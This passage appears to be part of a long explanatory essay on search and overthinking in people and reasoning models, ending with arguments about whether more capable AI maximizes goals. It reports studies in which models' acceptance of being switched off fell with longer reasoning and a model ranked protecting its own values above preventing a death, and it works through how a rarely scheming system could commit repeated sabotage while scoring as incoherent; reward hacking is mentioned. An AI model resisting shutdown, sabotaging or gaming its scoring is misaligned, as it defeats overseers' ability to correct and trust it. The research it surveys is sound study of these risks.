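Research on expertise offers better evidence about such people, because it counted the options they considered and judged their choices by an outside standard. The strongest chess players in de Groot's and Gobet's studies considered only three or four first moves on average, and usually chose well. Experienced doctors in Nendaz and colleagues' study considered no more diagnoses than residents did, but were far more accurate. In those settings, people can choose well without an exhaustive search if they know which options to consider. It is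 still uncertain whether cognitive ability gives people the same advantage in unfamiliar choices.

An experiment could settle this by assigning the goal and the amount of search separately. Researchers could ask car dealers and people who know nothing about cars to choose one of 40 used cars, and have independent experts value each car beforehand. Half of each group would earn a bonus only for choosing the car with the best value for its price, and the other half for choosing any car in the top ten. Within each half, some participants would have to inspect all 40 cars. Others could inspect only five, which they would choose using a list of basic facts about the cars. Everyone would also take a reasoning test.

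If dealers chose equally good cars after inspecting five as after inspecting 40, while novices did much worse with five, dealers would be using skilled selection in place of exhaustive search. If novices with high reasoning scores also lost little by inspecting only five, cognitive ability would help people search selectively even without expertise. Comparing the two bonuses would show whether aiming for the best improves the choice when people search the same amount. Random assignment would rule out reverse causation, and the valuations would measure how well people chose without relying on their own reports.

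## Reasoning models: returns to longer thinking and overthinking

Researchers can rarely control how much a person thinks before deciding, but they often can with AI models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and users can often choose how much it writes. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to during training. Researchers usually measure the length of a model's reasoning in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A hundred tokens are about 80 English words.

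### Three ways to search

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several uses of extra test-time compute, including longer deliberation, multiple samples, verification and search over partial solutions. The simplest is a longer chain of reasoning, in which the model keeps writing, tries another approach or checks its work. Each step builds on what the model has already written, so it can correct an early mistake or carry it forward.

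A model can also answer the same question several times, with some randomness in each attempt. A vote or a checker then selects the final answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. The chance that at least three of five attempts are right is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.68

If each of five attempts has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote lowers the chance of success to 32 per cent. Voting makes answers more consistent, but it doesn't remove bias. A checker that always recognizes the right answer needs only one correct attempt, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. More attempts are therefore most useful when checking an answer is easier than finding it.

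In tree search, a program branches out from several partial solutions, estimates how promising each is, and extends the best. Game programs have worked this way for decades.

### Search and training in game programs

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the game's result and assigns a probability to each possible move. The tree search favours moves with a high probability, a high estimated value and few earlier visits. The probabilities and estimates serve much like a chess master's candidate moves and judgment, respectively.

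*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. With one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Its playing strength increased more with thinking time than Stockfish's did, so a program that searches selectively can still gain a lot from searching longer.

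AlphaZero examined fewer positions but did not necessarily use less computation, because it had to run a neural network for each one. It played on four specialized chips, and its training used 5,000 chips just to generate practice games. Both programs had a fixed minute per move and could not save time for difficult positions, so the match did not test how well they could allocate time.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess network that plays without explicit search. They had Stockfish score every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, and trained the network to predict the 15.3 billion scores. To choose a move, the network predicts a score for each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without calculating any replies. In fast games on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which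 is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

The network solved 95 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only about 1 per cent of their starting positions had appeared in its training, so it was not simply remembering positions. But its skill depends on search that Stockfish had already done, which would have taken a single copy of the engine about 8,864 days. Human masters similarly benefit from earlier analysis when they memorize openings.

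Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a program based on it, with and without tree search. The policy network picks a move directly from the current position, and the value network evaluates the position after each legal move. The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament between programs.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 search simulations |
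|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search raised Leela's rating by 440 points over its value network alone, which gives it an expected score of about 93 per cent against the version without search. Leela without search was almost as strong as AlphaZero with search, so better training can replace a good deal of search. A newer version of Leela plays at grandmaster level with its policy network alone, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). It won all five games against a person rated above 2100, but that is too few games to measure its strength.

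Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between computation in training and computation during play in Hex, a board game whose difficulty depends on the size of the board. A program trained with ten times more computation could play equally well with about ten times less computation during play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses some of Jones's results, notes that the programs had used the same amount of tree search throughout training. Any difference in their results when they searched more or less during play was therefore due to that search alone.

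If the exchange is exactly one for one, the best division of computation depends on how often people will use the program. Let C be the computation spent on training, c the computation per move and n the number of moves the program will ever play. A given strength requires C × c to equal some constant K, so the total is

C + nc = C + nK/C

Total computation is smallest when C = √(nK), where training uses as much computation as all the moves together. A program that will play 100 times as many moves should get ten times the training and use a tenth of the computation per move. Language models may not follow the same rule, since Jones studied only one type of program in one game.

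### When more computation pays

An average score can hide the effects of extra effort. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of a set of questions correctly on its low effort setting and 70 per cent on both medium and high. The high setting may still do better than medium on hard questions if it does worse on easy ones, because the gains and losses would cancel out in the average.

Further attempts can be worth more on very hard problems. One correct solution to an open mathematical problem is valuable if mathematicians can check it, so a low success rate per attempt matters less. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give an 87 per cent chance of at least one solution. Another 100 attempts raise that chance only to 98 per cent.

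### Longer reasoning on misleading questions

Overthinking is further reasoning that doesn't improve the answer or makes it worse. Early research focused mainly on the wasted computation. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) examined excessive computation in models like OpenAI's o1, and *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) tested for it on simple questions from a wider range of subjects. Evidence that longer reasoning can make answers worse came from tasks designed to test for this effect.

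Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave nine reasoning models easy questions with distracting details. In one question, a person has an apple and an orange, and a friend says there is a 61 per cent probability that they are of two particular varieties. The model has to say how many fruits there are. Other questions contained irrelevant computer code instead of probabilities.

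In the controlled version of the experiment, the researchers asked for different amounts of reasoning, using instructions such as "think harder" and a token limit. In the natural version, they did not mention length. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all the probability questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85 to 90 per cent with longer reasoning in both versions. Its accuracy on questions with irrelevant code fell to about 80 per cent in the controlled version. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on probability questions with five distractors fell from 70 to 30 per cent in the natural version, but did not show this pattern in the controlled version. OpenAI's o3 had more stable accuracy on the probability questions, and its accuracy on the code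 questions rose with more reasoning in the controlled version.

Familiar wording could also mislead the models. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, as in a well-known probability puzzle, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models often recognized the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant details tended to improve accuracy on such questions, especially for o3, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognize. Resemblance to a known case similarly misled the residents who read the banker's ECG.

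Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. With no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. The simple-heuristics view predicts this result when someone has little experience of how useful each cue is. When the prompt included other students' facts and grades, the model kept relying on study hours, and longer reasoning did little harm. The effect varied between models, and Qwen3-32B predicted better with longer reasoning even without examples.

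Gema and colleagues chose tasks where they expected longer reasoning to lower accuracy, so their results do not show that it usually does. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned.

The study also included questions without a factual answer, such as how the model would feel about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3, and barely changed for DeepSeek-R1. Across all the safety-related tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's decline was the only clear trend of its kind that the researchers could examine through the model's written reasoning, so it is not evidence of a general tendency.

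### Does length cause the errors?

A model that gets stuck on a question may write more and answer wrongly. Longer answers would then be less accurate even if the extra reasoning did no harm, just as chess players' slowest moves can be their worst because the positions were hard. Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty but not for differences between attempts, because a model can take a bad approach in one attempt and a good one in the next.

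A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model gets stuck in 20 per cent of its attempts and then writes a long answer that is right 40 per cent of the time. Its other answers are short and right 95 per cent of the time. Among five attempts, the shortest answer almost never comes from a stuck attempt, so it is right about 95 per cent of the time. The longest comes from a stuck attempt with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, so it is right only 58 per cent of the time. Accuracy falls by 37 points from the shortest answer to the longest, even though the extra length didn't make any answer worse.

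DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70 to 30 per cent could have this explanation, since it appeared only when the model determined its own reasoning length. The controlled version is better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because the researchers set the budget for every question and averaged over all the answers at that budget. Claude Opus 4's accuracy also fell in the controlled version. But answer length followed the requested budget only loosely, and telling a model to think harder may change how it reasons as well as how much it writes.

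### Abandoned correct answers

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of thinking more directly. They tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. If a model was about to finish early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached its token limit, they made it answer.

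| Token limit | DeepSeek-R1-32B, correct | s1-32B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The main result is diminishing returns. Raising the token limit from 500 to 4,000 increased R1's accuracy by 18 points, while raising it from 4,000 to 12,000 added 9 more. The final decline in accuracy is much less certain. Each of the 60 problems is worth 1.7 points, so R1's fall of 0.9 points is about half a problem, and s1's fall is about one. On 198 difficult science questions, R1's accuracy fell by 2.5 points, or about five questions, between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens.

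Zhou and colleagues also counted how often R1 changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, as its limit increased. They report that harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens onwards. This contradicts the table, which shows accuracy rising between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens. Accuracy can rise only if more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The counts are therefore unreliable, although harmful changes did occur and can be studied individually.

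The researchers read 80 examples in which R1 reached the right answer and later abandoned it. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In one counting problem, it found the correct answer of 220 within 4,000 tokens, then changed it to 198 to correct for suspected double counting. In 16 examples, it tried another valid method and made a mistake carrying it out. In the other 10, its reasoning became repetitive or unfocused.

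Adding "Wait" might itself have caused some of these reversals, since the word can prompt the model to reconsider what it has written. To test this, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 answers of more than 8,000 tokens that R1 had written without any prompting. Accuracy declined with length in much the same way. But the earlier objection applies here too, because R1 writes more when a problem is hard for it. It was right 72 per cent of the time when it wrote fewer than 4,000 tokens and 45 per cent when it wrote more than 12,000. Zhou and colleagues themselves interpret this pattern as a sign of difficulty and uncertainty.

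Even if long reasoning never made answers worse, it could still be too expensive. Zhou and colleagues subtract a cost from accuracy:

U(t) = accuracy at t tokens − λ(t / 16,000)

where λ is how much accuracy a person would give up to avoid using the full 16,000 tokens. With R1's results, the best limit in the table is 12,000 tokens if λ is zero, 8,000 if it is 0.1 and 4,000 if it is 0.5. As in the allocation view, the right time to stop depends on what the computation is worth elsewhere.

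*Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) proposes that accuracy can also rise and then fall because longer reasoning makes a model's answers more varied. Suppose its answers follow a normal curve centred one unit away from the truth. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2 per cent of answers fall within 0.1 of the truth. The share rises to about 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 1, then drops to 3.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 2. Accuracy improves and then declines, although the average answer gets no closer to the truth.

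On this account, the early gains from longer reasoning are partly an illusion. But greater variety is unlikely to explain why R1's accuracy on contest problems nearly doubled, because each problem has one exact answer that a model would seldom reach by chance. The study concludes that one very long chain of reasoning is a poor use of a fixed budget and that several shorter attempts may use it better. This conclusion does not depend on how much of the gain is real.

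### What models do as they reason

Researchers have applied the categories that Schoenfeld developed for people solving mathematical problems to reasoning models, because token counts do not show whether a model is making progress or repeating itself. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began by labelling by hand 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 38 problems from the SAT, an American college admission test. They used Schoenfeld's six activities and a seventh, monitoring, for moments when the model hesitates or comments on its progress.

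*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, covers 15 models and 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems. GPT-5 labelled 410,991 sentences, and its labels matched those of human annotators for 86 per cent of a test sample. The table compares Qwen-3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, and adds its reasoning on 50 grade-school problems. The remaining text restated the question or gave the answer.

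| Share of the text | Olympiad problems, reasoning off | Olympiad problems, reasoning on | Grade-school problems, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing | 13% | 26% | 6% |
| Planning | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| Implementing | 66% | 37% | 16% |
| Exploring | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Verifying | 3% | 11% | 56% |
| Monitoring | 0.3% | 2% | 2% |

With reasoning off, the model mostly carried out one approach, as Schoenfeld's students did. With reasoning on, it wrote nearly five times as much on the olympiad problems and used far more of its text to explore alternatives and check its work.

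Li and colleagues searched 500 solutions by five models for patterns that predicted whether the answer was right. Longer solutions and those with a larger share of exploring were more often wrong. In solutions with right answers, exploring was more often followed by monitoring or further analysis. Schoenfeld's mathematician likewise soon dropped his bad ideas. The analysis did not control for problem difficulty. Hard problems probably lead to both more exploring and more wrong answers, so the pattern does not show that exploring less would help.

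The effect of shortening a model's reasoning depends on which steps the model drops. Li and colleagues compared three methods of training a small model to write less. One, called L1, cut its average length from 9,897 to 2,437 tokens but also removed many of the steps in which the model checked its work and returned to analysis. Another cut the length only to 5,312 tokens and left this pattern of checking and returning largely intact. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes a more recent method, which trains models on their own confidence and also shortens reasoning while hardly changing the share of it spent on each activity.

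### Fitting length to difficulty

On the allocation view, a capable model should write little on easy problems and more on hard ones it can solve with further work. On 500 problems with five levels of difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found that R1 did best with about 1,000 tokens at the easiest level and 7,500 at the hardest.

Models write more on harder problems, but they adjust imperfectly. When R1 chose its own length on these problems and the contest problems, its longest answers were mostly to hard problems. But over half of all its answers were longer than 8,000 tokens, which is beyond the best limit even for the hardest of the 500 problems. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites research by Su and colleagues suggesting that models write too much on simple problems and too little on harder ones, where they miss important steps.

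Qwen-3-32B's solutions to grade-school problems are another sign of poor adjustment, since more than half of the text was checking. Checking may take little computation when a problem needs little other work, but a model that reliably solves such problems gains little from it. DeepSeek-R1 spent only 8 per cent of its text on checking for the same problems, so not all reasoning models have this fault.

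Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. Researchers could test whether newer models allocate their reasoning better by giving each model the same problems at several fixed token limits, then letting it choose its own length. A model that allocates well should choose a length close to the best limit for each problem, and should get more answers right than if it had divided the same total number of tokens equally among the problems.

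### Diagnosis when tests cost money

In medicine, computation is usually a small part of the cost of a model's search, because each question and test also takes time and money. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a task that measures both accuracy and these costs. The doctor or model starts with a summary of two or three sentences and can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. Another model reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from an American health system's list.

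The Microsoft researchers also built a system, MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five roles. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests that distinguish between them, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one questions expensive tests and one checks for mistakes.

| Doctor or system | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
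| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with cost limits | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without cost limits | 82% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels using o3 | 86% | $7,184 |

Among the models used on their own, more accurate ones tended to order more tests. Nori and colleagues think weaker models considered too few diagnoses and so never ordered the test that would have settled the case. Doctors who spent more were also more accurate on average, though with more variation. But in Nendaz and colleagues' study, experienced internists were more accurate than residents while collecting slightly fewer findings. Those patients had more ordinary complaints, for which an experienced doctor is more likely to think of the right diagnosis early.

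MAI-DxO can match o3's accuracy while spending much less on tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests totaling $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered poisoning in the hospital from the start, asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Running the model cost only about 15 cents per case, so more computation is well worth paying for if it avoids even one unnecessary test.

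The comparison with doctors is less fair than the table suggests. The doctors were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to specialists. They could not use search engines or other online references, because the original cases were available on the internet. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304, but this difference did not favour the models, which tended to do better on the recent cases. Most of the recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have got these results by remembering the published answers.

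None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that a patient did not have. A system that always treats rare diseases as likely could do well on this benchmark but order far too many tests in an ordinary clinic.

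## What human evidence can say about more capable AI

Chess grandmasters usually consider only a few first moves, experienced doctors ask only some of the questions they could, and people who score well on ability tests still contradict themselves when they choose between gambles. Some researchers find this kind of evidence reassuring about AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. Even the most capable people do not maximize.
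2. More capable AI systems will resemble them in this.
3. An AI system with a wrong goal is most dangerous if it maximizes, because it would then pursue that goal at the expense of everything else.

If all three are true, the danger from extreme pursuit of a wrong goal is smaller than many people fear.

The word "maximize" is ambiguous here too. Studies of experts mostly measure how much they search, and studies of cognitive ability mostly measure how consistently people choose, but the danger in the third premise depends on what a system achieves. The argument therefore works only if selective search or inconsistent choices make an agent much worse at reaching its goal.

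### Agents that only approximate maximization

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives a theoretical version of the argument. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) Grace defines utility maximization as always doing what maximizes a particular utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, given a set of beliefs about the world. A maximizer has a reason to control anything that affects the outcome, which can bring it into conflict with almost everyone. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but they might still compete for the energy to make them.

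No physical system can do all the calculations that utility maximization requires, so every real agent only approximates it. Grace calls such agents pseudo-agents and places them roughly on a spectrum. An ordinary thermostat is at one end. A better one might also control the windows. A system near the other end upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

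Grace thinks many useful AI systems could stay far from that extreme. A robot that follows a huge number of if-then rules might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to keep it tidy. Buyers want systems that can work out for themselves how to reach an objective, but without harmful side effects. If stronger maximizers cause more of these, the most profitable systems may be only moderately goal-directed. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

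Inconsistent preferences are wasteful, so an agent has an incentive to correct them, which is one reason to expect systems to become better maximizers. Grace replies that nobody knows how strong this incentive is, and that a correction can fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences still form a cycle, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples.

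Grace presents these points as gaps in the case for catastrophe and acknowledges that some can probably be filled. She writes that humans may not be very far along the spectrum but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming, and she doesn't claim that approximate maximizers are safe.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made the stronger claim that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent, so their behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of a single goal. If this "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds for AI, a very intelligent system is more likely to cause accidents through erratic behaviour than to take over the world in pursuit of one objective.

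Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with a small survey, and *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. One person listed AI models, a second non-human organisms, a third well-known humans and a fourth institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell either group his hypothesis. The entries that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second, and this was true among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike.

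The survey measured opinions, not behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot study because the participants were a few scientists he knew with similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. The instructions they received described coherence in several ways, including having a single fixed utility function, pursuing consistent goals and not undermining oneself. A large company may score badly on having a single utility function just because it pursues many goals, even if it pursues them all well. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that people may judge a crow less coherent than a sea anemone because they understand fewer of the crow's actions.

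Even if the correlation is real, a less coherent agent can be more powerful than a more coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. In an invented example, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30 per cent coherently has an effective capability of 30. One critic made a similar point about the United States Congress, which ranked among the least coherent institutions. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, its incoherence would do little to protect anyone who stood in its way.

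### Selective search and cheap computation

Selective search can produce very strong results. AlphaZero, for example, beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions. Leaving most moves unexamined doesn't make a grandmaster less dangerous to an opponent, and searching selectively wouldn't make a capable AI system with a harmful goal less dangerous either.

Human limits may also be a poor guide to the limits of machines. On the allocation view, people stop searching because further thought takes time and attention they could use elsewhere. An AI system may be able to think faster, run many copies at once and work without getting tired. In the stopping example, a novice who lost 0.02 per option accepted the first one worth at least 0.80. A searcher who followed the same rule but lost only 0.0002 per option would hold out for 0.98 and examine 50 options on average. This searcher would still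 be a satisficer but would get very close to the best possible result.

AI would still face limits even if computation were plentiful. Reasoning models can overthink, and some facts can only be learned from new experiments. But these limits apply to good and bad goals alike. They are reasons to expect an AI to make slower progress towards a wrong goal, but not reasons to expect it to ignore that goal.

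The human evidence does not clearly support the hot mess theory either. The first premise may be true of people at every level of ability, but people with higher cognitive ability made slightly more consistent choices, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

### Preferences in larger models

A similar trend appears in language models, according to Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted utilities to the answers, using a formula that allows for some inconsistency:

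P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)]

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. If x's average utility is one point higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, made choices that fitted such utilities better and contained fewer cycles like the one in Grace's fruit example. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The largest models also acted on these utilities to some extent. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than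 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models have more coherent values, some of them disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But a model forced to choose between two options may express a preference when it would otherwise express none. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared ratings of the value of lives in different countries on scales with and without a neutral midpoint. Scores were more uniform with the midpoint, and a ranking of countries appeared when it was removed.

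Preferences also depend on the task a model is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The order of the 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same (the average rank correlation between contexts was 0.96), but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another.

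Some of these changes concern safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI system's own values above preventing one death. It did so for two regions when it wrote a video script, and for none in the other contexts. In a separate experiment on country preferences, paraphrasing the question had much less effect than changing the task, so sensitivity to wording does not fully explain the problem.

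In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model should choose a better version of an outcome over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse version. The table shows how often the results for all seven versions followed this rule.

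| Version of GPT-5.4 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| Mini | 54% | 74% |
| Standard (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning made choices more consistent at every model size, but the largest model was less consistent than the mid-sized one. The test is strict, because one changed answer in 20 can break the rule. It also covers different models from *Utility Engineering*, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. A model can rank a fixed list of outcomes consistently and still respond inconsistently when the outcomes change.

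Stated preferences may also have little influence on behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) rewarded models for good essays, translations and other writing by offering them outcomes the models had ranked highly. They conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model will work towards what it chose. However, a model that already writes as well as it can would also show no improvement, so a better test would use tasks in which the model can trade one goal against another.

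### Measuring the consistency of errors

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, moved from opinions about coherence to measurements of mistakes. They asked whether a model that attempts the same task many times fails in the same way each time. As in the research on heuristics, they divided error into squared bias and variance. They then calculated the share due to variance:

error incoherence = total variance / total error

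The totals cover all the questions in a set. Variance here means variation between repeated attempts by one trained model, not between models trained on different samples. Error incoherence is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer and approaches 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

The researchers calculated it in several ways, with similar results. The version based on the Brier score is the easiest to illustrate. In this invented example, a question has four options and the right answer is A:

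| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| A 60%, and B, C and D 13.3% each | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also tried to fix software problems from SWE-bench, and the researchers recorded which automated tests their code passed. Finally, they answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

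### Longer reasoning and larger models

In all these settings, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared each model's attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but errors were much more incoherent in the longer attempts. They found the same result on SWE-bench for attempts with more actions.

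Giving models larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The extra incoherence when a model writes more than usual therefore seems to come from whatever made it write more, perhaps getting stuck, rather than from length alone.

Averaging several of o4-mini's answers also helped, because variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts while bias stayed the same. In the second row of the table, averaging five attempts would lower error incoherence from 0.60 to about 0.23. Averaging is harder when a system acts in the world, because it often cannot undo an action and try again.

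On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest ones, error incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Gemma3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama3 models were an exception on the hardest questions. Larger models were also more accurate, so their error incoherence could rise without their behaviour varying more in absolute terms. Between the second and last rows of the table, for example, variance falls from 0.48 to 0.18 while error incoherence rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

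Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that larger networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. They imagine an AI system that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still see a risk in wrong goals, because a more capable model may pursue them more reliably if developers reward the wrong thing. They therefore recommend more work on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, in which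 a system exploits flaws in how its developers score it.

### What errors reveal about goals

Critics of the study on online forums object that error incoherence is weak evidence about a system's goals. A wrong answer to a science question usually reflects a lack of knowledge, whether or not the model repeats it. In the experiment with small networks, bias also measured a lack of skill, since none of the networks had a competing goal. An agent with one fixed goal can also have good reasons to vary its actions. For example, the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look inconsistent to anyone who recorded only the moves.

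Sohl-Dickstein replied that AI companies work hard to reduce total errors but do not try to change the mix of bias and variance. He asks what the remaining failures of a very powerful model will look like. If they are mostly variance, a wrong goal is less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or from day to day. He also argued that a system that schemes against its developers would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome.

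That last reply holds if the system schemes on every attempt, but not if it does so rarely. Suppose A in the last row of the table means doing the job properly and B means one specific act of sabotage. The system then commits the same sabotage in a tenth of its attempts, yet its error incoherence is 0.90. A company that ran 1,000 copies could expect about 100 identical acts of sabotage. So a system can have a high score even when many of its copies pursue the same harmful goal.

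Another critic suggests that the type of question could explain why error incoherence rises with reasoning length. On some questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make any of them look plausible. Longer attempts would then produce a wider range of wrong answers even if the model's pursuit of a goal had not changed. The second and third rows of the table show this effect, with accuracy at 60 per cent in both but higher error incoherence when the wrong answers are spread over three options. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out, because the question itself determines which answers a short or long argument can make plausible.

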